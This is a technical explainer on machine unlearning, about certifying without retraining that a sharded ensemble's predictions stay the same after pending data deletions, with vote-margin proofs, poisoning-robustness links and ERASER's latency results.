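# Verifying that a model's predictions stay unchanged after deleting training data, without executing the deletion

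## What it means for a prediction to survive a deletion

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of particular training examples from a trained machine-learning model. It grew largely out of privacy laws, in the European Union and elsewhere, that let people ask a company to erase their personal data. Removing someone's data from a trained model can be slow, and people keep sending the model queries in the meantime. Many of the answers would be the same with or without the deleted data. If a provider could identify those answers before the deletion, it could return them immediately and delete the data later.

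### How training data end up in a model

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for parameter values that fit the training examples. Suppose a film site holds ten viewers' ratings of a film, each between 0 and 1, and its model has a single parameter, the average rating, which is 0.6. The site recommends the film whenever the average is above 0.5. If a viewer who gave 0.9 asks for deletion and the site removes that row from its database, the stored average is still 0.6 and still includes the 0.9. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) start from the same observation about models in general in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, noting that removing a record from storage leaves its influence on the model in place. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Machine Unlearning*, that attackers can exploit this remaining influence,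 because a trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data.

The site can easily correct the average without looking at any other rating. The ratings add up to 6, so it subtracts the deleted 0.9 and divides by nine to get 0.567. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early unlearning method based on this principle, which rewrites the learning algorithm so that it depends on the data only through a small number of sums.

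Neural networks have no such sums. Training starts from random parameter values, then many times over draws a small random batch of examples and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain that this makes deletion hard because every step starts from the parameters that all the earlier steps produced. An example that comes up early therefore affects every later update, including the updates on other people's data. Subtracting the example's own steps would not undo this, since the other steps would also have been different without it.

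### Retraining and its substitutes

The sure way to remove the influence of deleted data is to retrain the model, using the same training procedure on only the data that remain. Researchers judge other deletion methods against this retrained model. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) write in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that training a modern deep-learning model can take several weeks and cost millions of dollars, which makes it impractical to retrain each time a user closes an account.

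Exact unlearning updates a model into one that training without the deleted data could have produced. Training is random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore require that training on an example and then unlearning it yield the same distribution of models as never having trained on it. Approximate unlearning takes less computation but only brings the model close to a retrained one. This closeness is either measured or defined statistically, usually with two tolerances, ε and δ, borrowed from the theory of data privacy.

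Yoon, Jun and No (2026) write in *Position* that exactness is rarely attainable for large models. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) says that even partial retraining takes too many resources once a model has billions or trillions of parameters.

The best-known exact method for smaller models is SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. The provider splits the training data into separate shards, trains one constituent model on each, and combines their predictions by majority vote. Each example is in only one shard, so deleting it requires retraining only one constituent model. The provider also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the parameters before adding each slice. Retraining can then resume from the last copy saved before the deleted example was added. With 20 shards of 50 slices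 each, Bourtoule and colleagues processed eight deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. The gain shrinks as the number of deletions grows, since eight random deletions already affect six or seven of the 20 shards on average. Splitting the data also does more harm on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset, the method processed 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster than full retraining, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) dropped by 19.45 points. Bourtoule and colleagues could cut that loss to about 2 points by starting from models already trained on other data.

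### Consistent predictions, and why the obvious test is useless

Even a fast retraining takes far longer than answering a query. Hu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *ERASER*, a system for running sharded ensembles as an online service, therefore ask whether a given answer has to wait for it at all. Write F0 for the current model, Ft for the model after the provider has carried out every deletion pending at time t, and z for the query. The prediction on z is consistent if

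F0(z) = Ft(z).

Consistency is specific to each query, since the same deletion can leave one answer unchanged and flip another. On the film site, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.567 but the recommendation stays the same, so the prediction is consistent.

Many predictions will probably stay consistent after a deletion. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the example of a dataset of shapes from which someone deletes two circles and a star. The retrained model still recognises the circles, because plenty of other circles remain, but it gets the star wrong, because there were few stars. Similarly, a model can learn to repeat an odd label, such as "chair" for a photograph of a cat, only if that photograph is in its training data. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor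 in Materials Machine Unlearning*, built artificial datasets out of families of similar records, deleted one record and retrained. They then measured the error on the deleted record as a multiple of the model's ordinary test error. The median was 0.326 when the record had been the only one in its family and 0.041 when another member remained.

Even if we expect consistency, we still need to establish it for a particular query. The obvious test is to compute both sides of the definition and compare them, but the right-hand side requires Ft, the model the provider was hoping not to compute yet. Hu and colleagues liken this to a locked door where "the key itself is locked behind that very door."

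We can check a prediction without executing the deletion by bounding how much the deletion could change the model's output. In a sharded ensemble, for instance, a deletion can change only the votes of the constituent models whose shards contain deleted data, so the prediction stays the same if the winning label has a large enough lead. A certificate is a computed proof of this kind, valid under stated assumptions, that a prediction is consistent, meaning that the deletion would not change it.

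### Sound but incomplete

Certificates of this sort usually err in one direction only, as the film site example shows. Suppose the site uses a quick rule that doesn't look up who is leaving. The rule uses only the facts that the ten ratings add up to 6 and that each lies between 0 and 1. After one deletion, the new average must be between (6 − 1)/9 = 0.556 and 6/9 = 0.667. The whole range is above 0.5, so the rule certifies that the recommendation survives no matter who leaves.

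If the average is instead 0.52, the same rule gives a range from (5.2 − 1)/9 = 0.467 to 5.2/9 = 0.578. This range includes 0.5, so the rule cannot certify the prediction. But if all ten ratings lie between 0.4 and 0.6, no single deletion can pull the average below (5.2 − 0.6)/9 = 0.511, so the prediction would not change. The rule fails to certify it because the lower bound allows for deleting a rating of 1, and no rating is that high.

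Such a rule is sound because it never certifies a prediction that could change, but incomplete because it may fail to certify one that would not. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for neural networks, uses "verification" only for methods that are both sound and complete, and "certification" for those that are only sound. Completeness usually takes more computing time, and giving it up is less harmful here than giving up soundness. A missed certificate means that one query waits for an update the provider owed anyway, whereas a false one means that the provider returns an answer the deleted data decided. A rule that never certifies anything is also sound, so a good method differs from a poor one in how many of the consistent predictions it certifies and how much computation that takes.

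### What a guarantee can be about

Two methods can both promise that a prediction survives and mean quite different things by it. They can differ in four ways.

Guarantees differ in which deletions they cover. A provider with a queue of requests knows exactly which examples will be deleted, and Hu and colleagues check consistency against that list. Sosnin and colleagues give a far stronger guarantee, which covers the removal of any examples up to a fixed number k, the deletion budget. A training set of 50,000 examples contains about 2.7 × 10^40 different sets of ten, and with a budget of ten, the prediction must stay the same whichever set is deleted. The provider can issue this certificate before any request arrives and use it until the budget runs out. The certificate also holds when people choose their deletions in reaction to the model. Mercuri and colleagues think this is likely, because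 someone who has learned of a model's decision about them may be more inclined to ask for deletion. However, fewer predictions qualify for the stronger guarantee. On the film site with an average of 0.6, the quick rule certifies the recommendation against any one deletion but not against any two, which could bring the average down to (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5.

A certificate guarantees a limit on how much a deletion can change a model's output, whereas an influence estimate only forecasts the change approximately. The classic influence estimate assumes that the model responds roughly linearly to a small change in its training data, and extrapolates. It takes little compute and is often useful, but it has no guarantee, and Sosnin and colleagues note that such approximations can be inaccurate for neural networks. An estimate that the score will move by 0.01 leaves open a move of 0.2, which a certificate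 that the score moves by at most 0.05 would rule out, as long as its assumptions hold.

A promise can also concern the label or the scores behind it. Most classifiers compute a score for each possible label and output the label with the highest score. The film site's score moves from 0.6 to 0.567, but its label stays the same. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) relies on this in a linear classifier, which outputs one label for positive scores and the other for negative ones. No label changes as long as up to K deletions move each score by less than its distance from zero. Hu and colleagues promise only an unchanged label because they assume that outsiders see nothing else. If a service also displays its confidence, say "cat, 93%", its answer can change even when the label doesn't. Accuracy after a deletion also doesn't show that the scores stayed the same. Polat and colleagues predicted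 a numerical property of crystal structures with two differently tuned models, and the tuning that left the smaller error after retraining also produced the larger change in prediction on more than half of the deletions they compared. A guarantee about parameters is less direct still, because knowing that two models' parameters are close together does not directly show whether their predictions agree. This is Sosnin and colleagues' main complaint about earlier unlearning certificates.

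The last difference comes from the randomness of training. Sosnin and colleagues assume that retraining would start from the same initial parameters, go through the data in the same order and use the same settings, such as the step size. Under these assumptions, each possible deletion leads to one fixed retrained model, and any change in the prediction is due to the deletion alone. They state that their certificates hold only under these assumptions, and that relaxing them requires more computation and loosens the bounds. In practice, retraining may well use new random choices, so the same deletion could lead to many different models. Suppose a provider retrained a hundred times and 97 of the models predicted "cat" while three predicted "dog". A certificate for one fixed retrained model would cover only one of the hundred. The three "dog" predictions might also have occurred if the provider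 had retrained without deleting anything.

Some quantities describe the spread of predictions across training runs. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a memorization score, which is the probability that a model trained with an example labels it correctly minus the probability that a model trained without it does. If the score is zero, the two probabilities are equal, but the model now in service and the one the provider eventually retrains may still give different answers.

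### Two neighbouring questions

Most research called "unlearning verification," which Xue and colleagues survey, asks whether a provider really carried out a deletion it claims to have made. The person asking is typically a user or an auditor, judging from outside after the fact. Here, the provider asks whether its own model's predictions would survive a deletion, before deleting anything. Answering one question does not answer the other. A prediction that is the same with or without the deletion gives an auditor no evidence that the deletion happened. Xu and colleagues give this as one reason auditing is hard, because removing a few examples barely changes a model and other users may have supplied similar ones. The same conditions help the provider, since they make its predictions more likely to survive a deletion.

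"Consistency" also has another meaning in the literature. Xu and colleagues call an unlearning method consistent if the model it produces gives the same predictions as a retrained model on a chosen set of examples. Mercuri and colleagues collect three measures of this: the distance between the two models' parameters, the percentage of test predictions on which they agree, and a statistical measure of the gap between their output distributions. All three evaluate an update by comparing the updated model with a retrained one. A consistent prediction in the sense of F0(z) = Ft(z) instead involves the current model, before any update. An exact unlearning method can therefore score perfectly on the surveys' measures even if the deletion changes the answer to a particular query.

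The two meanings overlap when the unedited model already predicts nearly what a retrained model would. Because this may be the case, Polat and colleagues argue that any test of an unlearning method should include the unedited model as a control. If the original model agrees with the retrained one on 99% of queries, then 99% agreement after unlearning is little evidence that the method works.

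## Counting votes in an ensemble trained on separate shards

Certifying a sharded ensemble's prediction by its lead in votes comes from research on data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data to make a model misbehave. An attacker who can add or remove any ten examples can do everything that ten deletion requests can do, so a guarantee against the attacker also covers the deletions. Training an ensemble and analysing its majority vote is still the most popular way to get guarantees against poisoning, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026).

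### From a vote margin to a deletion budget

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training example to a shard with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns the example into a number. For images, it adds up the pixel values, divides by the number of shards and uses the remainder as the shard number. As in SISA training, it then trains one neural network per shard and predicts by majority vote. Ties go to the label that comes earlier in a fixed list.

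Suppose label a wins with n_a votes and a rival label b has n_b. Removing one example changes the contents of one shard, so at most one model changes its vote. The most damaging change is from a to b, which shrinks the margin by two. After k deletions the margin has shrunk by at most 2k, so a still beats b if

2k ≤ n_a − n_b − t_b,

where t_b is 1 if b would win a tie against a, and 0 if a would. The largest k that satisfies this for every rival is the prediction's deletion budget.

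If 12 models in an ensemble of 20 vote for a, 7 for b and 1 for c, with ties going to a, the margin over b is 5 and the deletion budget is two. Two deletions can at worst turn the vote into 10 to 9, while three could turn it into 9 to 10. No budget can exceed half the number of shards, because even a unanimous vote becomes a tie when half the models switch to the same rival.

Levine and Feizi prove their result for insertions as well as deletions. Ruling out insertions would not improve the budget, because they make no assumption about how a model responds to a change in its shard.

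Votes can also be counted when the shards overlap. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) analyse bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. If each sample has m of the N training examples, it includes at least one of k deleted examples with probability 1 − (1 − k/N)^m. The prediction is certified to survive the deletions if the winner's lead, as a share of the votes from all possible samples, exceeds this probability. With 60,000 examples, samples of 100 and a lead of 50 percentage points, the certificate covers 414 deletions but only 172 altered examples, because an altered example can turn a vote for the winner into a vote for the rival, whereas a deletion only removes the samples that contained it from the count. Training a model on every possible sample is infeasible, so Jia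 and colleagues estimate the vote shares from, say, 1,000 models, and the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, object that the errors of such a certificate add up as a deployed model answers more queries. Their method keeps the fixed assignment but makes the training sets overlap. They cut the data into d times as many pieces, train d times as many models, and give each piece to d of them. An example still influences the same fraction of the ensemble, but the d models that use it often disagree already, so removing it cannot reduce the margin as much. This raised the share of test images with a certificate by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST (handwritten digits), 3.87 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 4.77 on a set of German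 traffic signs. However, each deletion a provider carries out now requires retraining d models instead of one.

### When the provider knows which deletions are pending

A provider with a queue of deletion requests can look up which shards contain the examples and how the models trained on those shards currently vote. Hu and colleagues use both facts in ERASER.

Let a be the label that currently wins on a query, and b any other label. Call a constituent model affected if its shard contains at least one example with a pending deletion. Then define:

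- γ1: the number of affected models that currently vote for a
- γ2: the number of affected models that currently vote for b
- γ3: the number of affected models that currently vote for any other label
- Γb = n_a − n_b − t_b: the current margin of a over b among all the models, less one if b would win a tie

The theorem is that the prediction is consistent if, for every rival b,

2γ1 + γ3 ≤ Γb.

To prove it, note first that the unaffected models keep their votes, since the deletions leave their data alone and the provider does not retrain them. The affected models might vote for anything after retraining. The worst outcome for a, in its contest with b, is that they all vote for b. The γ1 models that voted for a then each cost a one vote and give b one. The γ2 models voted for b already, so nothing changes. The γ3 models each give b a vote but take none from a. Writing n_a′ and n_b′ for the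 counts after the deletions, we have

n_a′ ≥ n_a − γ1

n_b′ ≤ n_b + γ1 + γ3.

Hu and colleagues' appendix prints both of these inequalities the wrong way round, but the theorem itself is correct. Subtracting the second from the first gives

n_a′ − n_b′ ≥ n_a − n_b − 2γ1 − γ3.

Label a still beats label b if the left-hand side is at least t_b, which the theorem's condition ensures. If the condition holds for every rival b, a still wins.

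Both bounds are exact when every affected model votes for b. So if the condition fails for some rival, a loses under some possible set of new votes, and the votes and the list of affected shards alone are not enough to certify the prediction. In practice, the certificate still misses some predictions that would not change, because a model that loses one example out of thousands will usually vote as it did before, and the theorem does not account for this.

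Hu and colleagues compare their condition with 2γ ≤ Γ, a direct adaptation of Levine and Feizi's condition, where γ = γ1 + γ2 + γ3 is the number of affected models and Γ is the smallest of the margins Γb. (Their appendix prints the largest, which would test a only against its weakest rival.) The older condition counts two votes of damage for every affected model, which is right only for models that now vote for a. It overstates the possible damage by 2γ2 + γ3 votes, so the new condition certifies every prediction that the older one does, and some others. Wang and colleagues had already used the same weights of two, one and zero in their proof. In an ensemble with separate shards, though, the weights help only when the provider knows which examples will be deleted. Otherwise, it has to assume that every deletion affects a model voting for a.

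In the earlier ensemble, with 12 votes for a, 7 for b and 1 for c, the pending deletions might affect two models that vote for a and one that votes for b. Against b, γ1 = 2, γ2 = 1 and γ3 = 0, so 2γ1 + γ3 = 4, which is within the margin of 5. Against c, the affected model that votes for b counts towards γ3, so the sum is 5, which is within the margin of 11. The new condition therefore certifies the prediction, but the older one does not, because 2γ = 6 is more than 5. If the deletions also affected a third model that votes for a, 2γ1 + γ3 against b would rise to 6, and the new condition would no longer certify the prediction.

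| Current votes of the affected models | 2γ1 + γ3 against b | 2γ | Worst final vote, a to b | Which condition certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two a | 4 | 4 | 10 to 9 | both |
| two a, one b | 4 | 6 | 10 to 9 | new only |
| two a, seven b, one c | 5 | 20 | 10 to 10, a wins the tie | new only |
| three a, one b | 6 | 8 | 9 to 10 | neither |

The third row shows the limit, with ten of the 20 models affected. If deletions affect more than half of the models, those models could all agree on a rival and outvote the rest, so even a unanimous prediction doesn't qualify.

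How soon this happens depends on the number of shards. Any number of deletions in one shard affects only one vote, but random deletions quickly reach many shards. With 20 shards, 14 random deletions affect more than half of the models on average, whether the dataset has ten thousand examples or ten million. With 1,200 shards, it takes about 830. The provider can reset the count by carrying out the pending deletions.

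### What the unaffected models must not contain

The proof puts no restriction on the affected models, so the provider can retrain them with new random seeds and the certificate still holds. This is an advantage over the neural-network certificates of Sosnin and colleagues, which require retraining to repeat the original random choices. An approximate update of the affected models would also leave the ensemble's answer unchanged, though the ensemble would then only approximate a retrained one.

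The unaffected models' votes must stay the same, and they do because the provider does not retrain those models. Levine and Feizi compare two complete training runs, one with the changed data and one without, so each untouched shard must produce an identical model in both. To ensure this, they sort the examples in each shard and fix the random seed. A provider that retrains only the affected shards can skip these precautions. If it later rebuilds the whole ensemble with new seeds, any vote could change, so earlier certificates do not cover the new ensemble.

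It is harder to ensure that the deleted data did not influence the models trained on the other shards. If it did, the vote count still correctly predicts the result of the provider's update, but that update is no longer exact unlearning. Training without the deleted data could have produced different models in every shard, and the proof does not apply to those models.

This can go wrong if the split into shards depends on the deleted examples. Levine and Feizi require an example's shard to depend only on the example itself, so that removing or reordering other examples cannot move it. If a provider sorted all its examples and assigned them to the shards in turn, the shards would be equal in size, but without one early example, every later example would have landed in a different shard. Grouping similar examples together has the same problem if the deleted ones helped to determine the groups.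 Assigning each example by its own random draw is safe. Hu and colleagues also recommend keeping the assignment unpredictable, because people who knew their shards could coordinate their deletion requests to affect as many models as possible.

Settings shared by all the models can also carry information between shards. If the provider chose the step size or the length of training by testing candidates on the full dataset, every model depends slightly on every example. Levine and Feizi found a less obvious case in the code they built on. Image models usually rescale their inputs using the average and spread of the pixel values in the training data. The code computed these constants from the whole training set, even when it trained a model on only a small part of it, so deleting a single image would have changed the input to every model in the ensemble. Levine and Feizi fixed this by computing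 the constants separately for each shard.

Sharing a pretrained component between shards is tempting because it can raise accuracy. In a second method, Levine and Feizi use all the training images, without their labels, to train a network that extracts useful features, and then train only a small classifier on each shard. With 50 shards on CIFAR-10, this raises accuracy from 70.16% to 90.89%. The method is sound against the attackers it was designed for, who can change labels but not images, because the shared network never uses a label. It would be unsound for deletions, which remove images that the shared network was trained on. Pretraining on outside data avoids the problem as long as nobody can ask for that data to be deleted. Bourtoule and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet and recovered most of the accuracy they had lost to sharding.

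### What sharding costs in accuracy

Using more shards raises the highest possible deletion budget but leaves each model with fewer training examples. Levine and Feizi measured both effects. In the table, the median certificate is the largest number of insertions or deletions for which the ensemble provably still gives the correct label on at least half of the test images.

| Dataset and training images | Shards | Ensemble accuracy | Average accuracy of one model | Median certificate |
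|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.52% | 23.20% | none |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 73.94% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 35.64% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that 20 images per shard still produce a usable ensemble. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 shards raises the highest possible budget from 25 to 125, but the median certificate falls from nine to five. Models trained on 200 photographs each make many mistakes, and the mistakes differ between models, so their votes are spread across more classes and the margins shrink relative to the size of the ensemble. Hu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell on all four of their datasets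 as they added shards, and that the individual models lost much more accuracy than the ensemble.

These certificates count only correct predictions, so they somewhat understate what a provider with pending deletions could do. Wrong predictions can also stay unchanged after a deletion. The ensemble with 1,000 shards has no median certificate because it classifies fewer than half of the images correctly, but many of its wrong predictions might stay unchanged too.

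There may be a limit to how much a better design could help. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, the largest number of poisoned examples that can be tolerated in a training set of N is roughly proportional to N/n. An ensemble with about n examples per shard would have N/n shards and could tolerate changes to a sizeable fraction of them. If the conjecture is right, Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that their constituent models need as few examples as possible to learn. The conjectured limit is for poisoning, though, and a method that only had to withstand deletions might exceed it.

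### Tighter certificates and larger models

Vote counting assumes that losing one example could make a model vote for any label. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) replace this assumption by calculating, for each shard and each label, how many training labels an attacker would have to change to make that shard's model vote for that label. They then find the combination of switched votes that overturns the result with the fewest label changes. They show that it is enough to compare the winning label with each rival separately, which takes time proportional to the square of the number of shards, whereas trying every combination would take exponential time.

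The same arithmetic would help with deletions. In the ensemble with votes of 12, 7 and 1, b overtakes a if three models switch from a to b. If each switch took at least three deletions rather than one, changing the result would take at least nine, and the deletion budget would rise from two to eight. When the provider knows which deletions are pending, it can simply count an affected model as unaffected if it can prove that the model's vote would stay the same.

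On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that ten shards with this extra information withstood 26.5% more changed labels in the median than 1,000 shards without it. Using fewer shards helps accuracy because each model can learn from a hundred times as many examples. However, their proof covers changed labels, not deletions, and the exact calculation inside each shard applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks. Using the method for deletions would require a certificate for each constituent model, which is much harder to obtain than a vote count.

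Deletion budgets are also pessimistic for many queries taken together, because each budget allows for the deletions that would be worst for its own query, when in reality the same deletions apply to all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, compute the largest number of predictions that one set of changes to the training data could alter. A provider could use this number to forecast how many of its answers will stay unchanged, but not which ones, so it could not use the number to justify sending any particular answer.

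Vote counting has also been applied to language models, but only for the data used to adapt them after pretraining. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have an ensemble vote on every token. The certificate for a later token holds only if the earlier ones stay the same, so the budget for a passage is the smallest budget of any token in it.

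They split a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers into 20 shards and trained models of one to four billion parameters. With the smallest model, plain vote counting certified 94.6% of first tokens against any one change to the data and 45.5% against any nine. With 20 votes, certifying against nine changes requires a lead of 19, which only a unanimous vote provides, so the models must have agreed unanimously on nearly half of the first tokens. On average, the first 6.1 tokens of an answer were certified against one change and the first half a token against nine. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised these averages to 8.1 and 0.8 tokens. Even against a single deletion, this setup could therefore certify only the opening words of a typical chatbot answer.

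The method suits short outputs better. Ghitu and Wicker also trained 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each on 100 examples, to choose which software tool to call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. For the median query, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to get a different valid tool call, close to the maximum of 250 that 500 shards allow. Running the models one after another on a single graphics processor increased the time per answer from 0.3 seconds to 150, though running all 500 in parallel would remove the delay. Training only the last three layers of each model made the ensemble about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

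In both experiments, all the models in the ensemble start from the same pretrained model. The certificates therefore cover deletions from the preference data or the tool-calling data, but not from the far larger pretraining corpus, which influences every vote.

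## Answering queries while deletions wait

Checking a vote against the list of pending deletions requires only counting, so a provider can do it for every query. Hu and colleagues measured how much waiting and retraining this saves in their ERASER system.

### Two simple policies

A provider that doesn't check for consistency has to decide whether to handle deletions or queries first. Under a deletion-first policy, it starts retraining as soon as a deletion request arrives and holds all queries until the new model is ready, so no answer comes from a model trained on data someone has asked to delete. But Hu and colleagues point out that data owners could exploit this policy by sending a new deletion request each time retraining finishes, which would keep the service from ever answering another query.

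Under a queries-first policy, the provider keeps answering from the old model and retrains in the background or once enough deletion requests have built up. Users get answers without delay, but the data awaiting deletion stay exposed to membership inference, an attack that uses a model's answers to infer whether a record was in its training data. Any poisoned examples among them also keep harming the model's predictions. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the same dilemma.

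ERASER answers every query that passes the consistency check, so the dilemma remains only for the queries that fail it.

### Three design choices and seven variants

Hu and colleagues leave three decisions to the provider. One is whether to answer queries while retraining, which takes more hardware, or to alternate between the two, which makes every query wait during retraining.

The provider must also decide when to retrain. It can do so after each deletion request, at the first query it cannot certify, or once the share of uncertified queries passes a threshold. Postponing saves work when several pending deletions are in the same shard, because retraining that shard's model once handles them all.

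The provider can hold an uncertified query until after retraining, or release the current answer anyway if the share of such answers stays below the threshold.

Hu and colleagues combine these options into seven variants and compare them with a deletion-first service on four datasets: Purchase (shopping records), MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Imagenette (photographs in ten classes). Each test used 20 shards and 5,000 requests, made up of 500 deletions and 4,500 queries. The requests arrived at random over a period long enough to retrain one constituent model 500 times in a row. The table gives the results for Purchase and Imagenette, with a threshold of 5% for the variants that use one.

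| Variant | Answers during retraining | Starts retraining | Uncertified queries | Average wait in seconds, Purchase / Imagenette | Models retrained, Purchase / Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion first | no | at each deletion | all queries wait | 14.73 / 1,387.59 | 500 / 500 |
| DIMP | yes | at each deletion | held | 0.01 / 14.76 | 500 / 500 |
| SUTP | no | at first uncertified query | held | 0.57 / 175.64 | 412 / 476 |
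| DUTP | yes | at first uncertified query | held | 0.14 / 45.24 | 412 / 476 |
| STTU | no | at threshold | released | 0.46 / 147.91 | 399 / 474 |
| DTTU | yes | at threshold | released | 0.15 / 39.95 | 399 / 474 |
| STTP | no | at threshold | held | 3.31 / 536.35 | 350 / 405 |
| DTTP | yes | at threshold | held | 3.14 / 521.77 | 350 / 405 |

DIMP has the shortest waits but saves no retraining, because it retrains a model for every deletion. STTP and DTTP save the most, up to 31% on SVHN, where they retrained 345 models instead of 500. The results table shows that 69% of the retraining remained, though one sentence in the paper gives 69% as the saving. These two variants also have the longest waits of the seven, because retraining for a held query starts only after enough other queries fail the check. For the same reason, answering queries during retraining hardly helps them, whereas it makes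 DUTP about four times faster than SUTP.

Most queries get an immediate answer, but a few can wait for minutes because retraining one Imagenette model takes about 513 seconds. The average wait is therefore a poor guide to how long an individual query will take.

### How the waiting time depends on the uncertified share

Hu and colleagues also derive a bound on the average wait. Let r be the time it takes to retrain one model, and suppose that deletion requests arrive at regular intervals of length g. Under the deletion-first policy, the expected wait for a query is

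W = r²/(2g) if r ≤ g

W = r − g/2 if r > g.

When r ≤ g, retraining is under way for a fraction r/g of the time, and a query that arrives during it waits r/2 on average, so the average wait across all queries is r²/(2g). When r > g, retraining is always under way. A query then has to wait for the retraining for the most recent deletion, which started g/2 earlier on average, so the average wait is r − g/2.

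Now let p be the probability that the provider cannot certify a query. For DIMP, the expected wait is at most

p × W.

The provider answers a certified query immediately. An uncertified query waits at most until the provider finishes all the retraining that was under way when the query arrived, the same wait as under the deletion-first policy. The provider may answer sooner because it repeats the check each time a model is ready.

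Hu and colleagues report that p is typically below 0.01, so DIMP should cut waits by a factor of at least 100. Measured waits fell by factors of 1,291 on Purchase, 802 on MNIST, 647 on SVHN and 94 on Imagenette.

Some of this improvement probably reflects a slow baseline. In the experiment, g equaled r on average, so the formula predicts a deletion-first wait of about 257 seconds on Imagenette. The measured wait was more than five times that. The formula assumes evenly spaced deletions, but random ones bunch together. The baseline also handles requests strictly in order, so one query between two deletions prevents the provider from retraining both models in parallel. A more flexible deletion-first service would have shorter waits, which would reduce ERASER's advantage.

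However, ERASER handles bursts of requests much better than the baseline. When Hu and colleagues concentrated the Imagenette requests around the middle of the period, the baseline's average wait rose to as much as 22,274 seconds (over six hours), while DIMP's was 17.2 seconds.

Imagenette gains the least because its models disagree most. It has only 13,394 images, fewer than 700 per shard, and its models are less accurate than those for the other datasets, so the margins are small and more queries fail the check. Hu and colleagues also mention the long retraining time, which explains why the waits on Imagenette are long in seconds but not why the improvement factor is small. The experiment used a longer period for datasets with slower retraining, so the number of deletions per retraining was the same for all four. In a real service, slow retraining would matter because more deletions would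 arrive while a model was retraining, leaving more models out of date at once.

Adding shards shortens the waits because each deletion affects a smaller part of the ensemble. Going beyond about 30 shards helped little on Purchase and SVHN, because the individual models became less accurate. Adding shards also increased retraining in the variants that postpone it, since fewer deletions landed in the same shard.

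### Attacks that waste the provider's time

The attack that shuts down a deletion-first service has little effect on DIMP. If a new deletion arrives each time retraining finishes, only one model is out of date at any moment, and that model's vote rarely decides the result. Hu and colleagues test two attacks aimed at ERASER itself.

Malicious users could delay answers by sending queries that are hard to classify. The models tend to disagree about an image of random noise, so the provider cannot certify the answer and has to retrain. When Hu and colleagues replaced between 10% and 100% of the query images with noise, waits grew longer and retraining became more frequent. They propose screening out such images beforehand, or discarding a query after the vote if the models' confidence is exceptionally low, and telling the user that the service cannot answer. This should work against pure noise.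 Ordinary photographs that happen to divide the models would be harder to filter out, and a strict filter would also reject unusual pictures from honest users.

In the other attack, data owners who know their shards coordinate their deletion requests to cycle through the shards, keeping requests for the same shard as far apart as possible. The provider can then rarely combine deletions, so it retrains close to one model per deletion. If the assignment to shards is unpredictable, the attackers can only send random deletions, but these already require a fair amount of retraining. Even without an attack, the variants that postpone retraining retrained between 405 and 476 models for 500 deletions on Imagenette.

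A provider could improve on random sharding if it knew who was likely to request deletion. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, suggests putting the data that people are most likely to ask to delete into one shard, to reduce retraining. This would also help with certification because the deletions would affect fewer models, as long as each example's shard depends only on that example.

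### Does an unchanged label leak anything?

Hu and colleagues argue that delaying a deletion adds no privacy risk as long as the provider releases only consistent answers. They assume that an attacker sees only labels. These match the labels an up-to-date model would have given, so the delay reveals nothing extra. The argument also applies to membership inference attacks that use only labels.

Their certification condition in fact supports a stronger claim, which they do not make. If u_a and u_b are the numbers of unaffected models that vote for the winning label a and for a rival b, and γ is again the number of affected models, the condition amounts to

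u_a ≥ u_b + γ + t_b,

where t_b accounts for ties as before. The current votes of the affected models do not appear in this condition. In the earlier ensemble of 20 models, with three affected, the other 17 cast 10 votes for a, 6 for b and 1 for c. Even if all three affected models vote for b, a wins by 10 to 9. The provider could work this out with the three affected models switched off, so a certified label need not involve any model trained on the deleted data.

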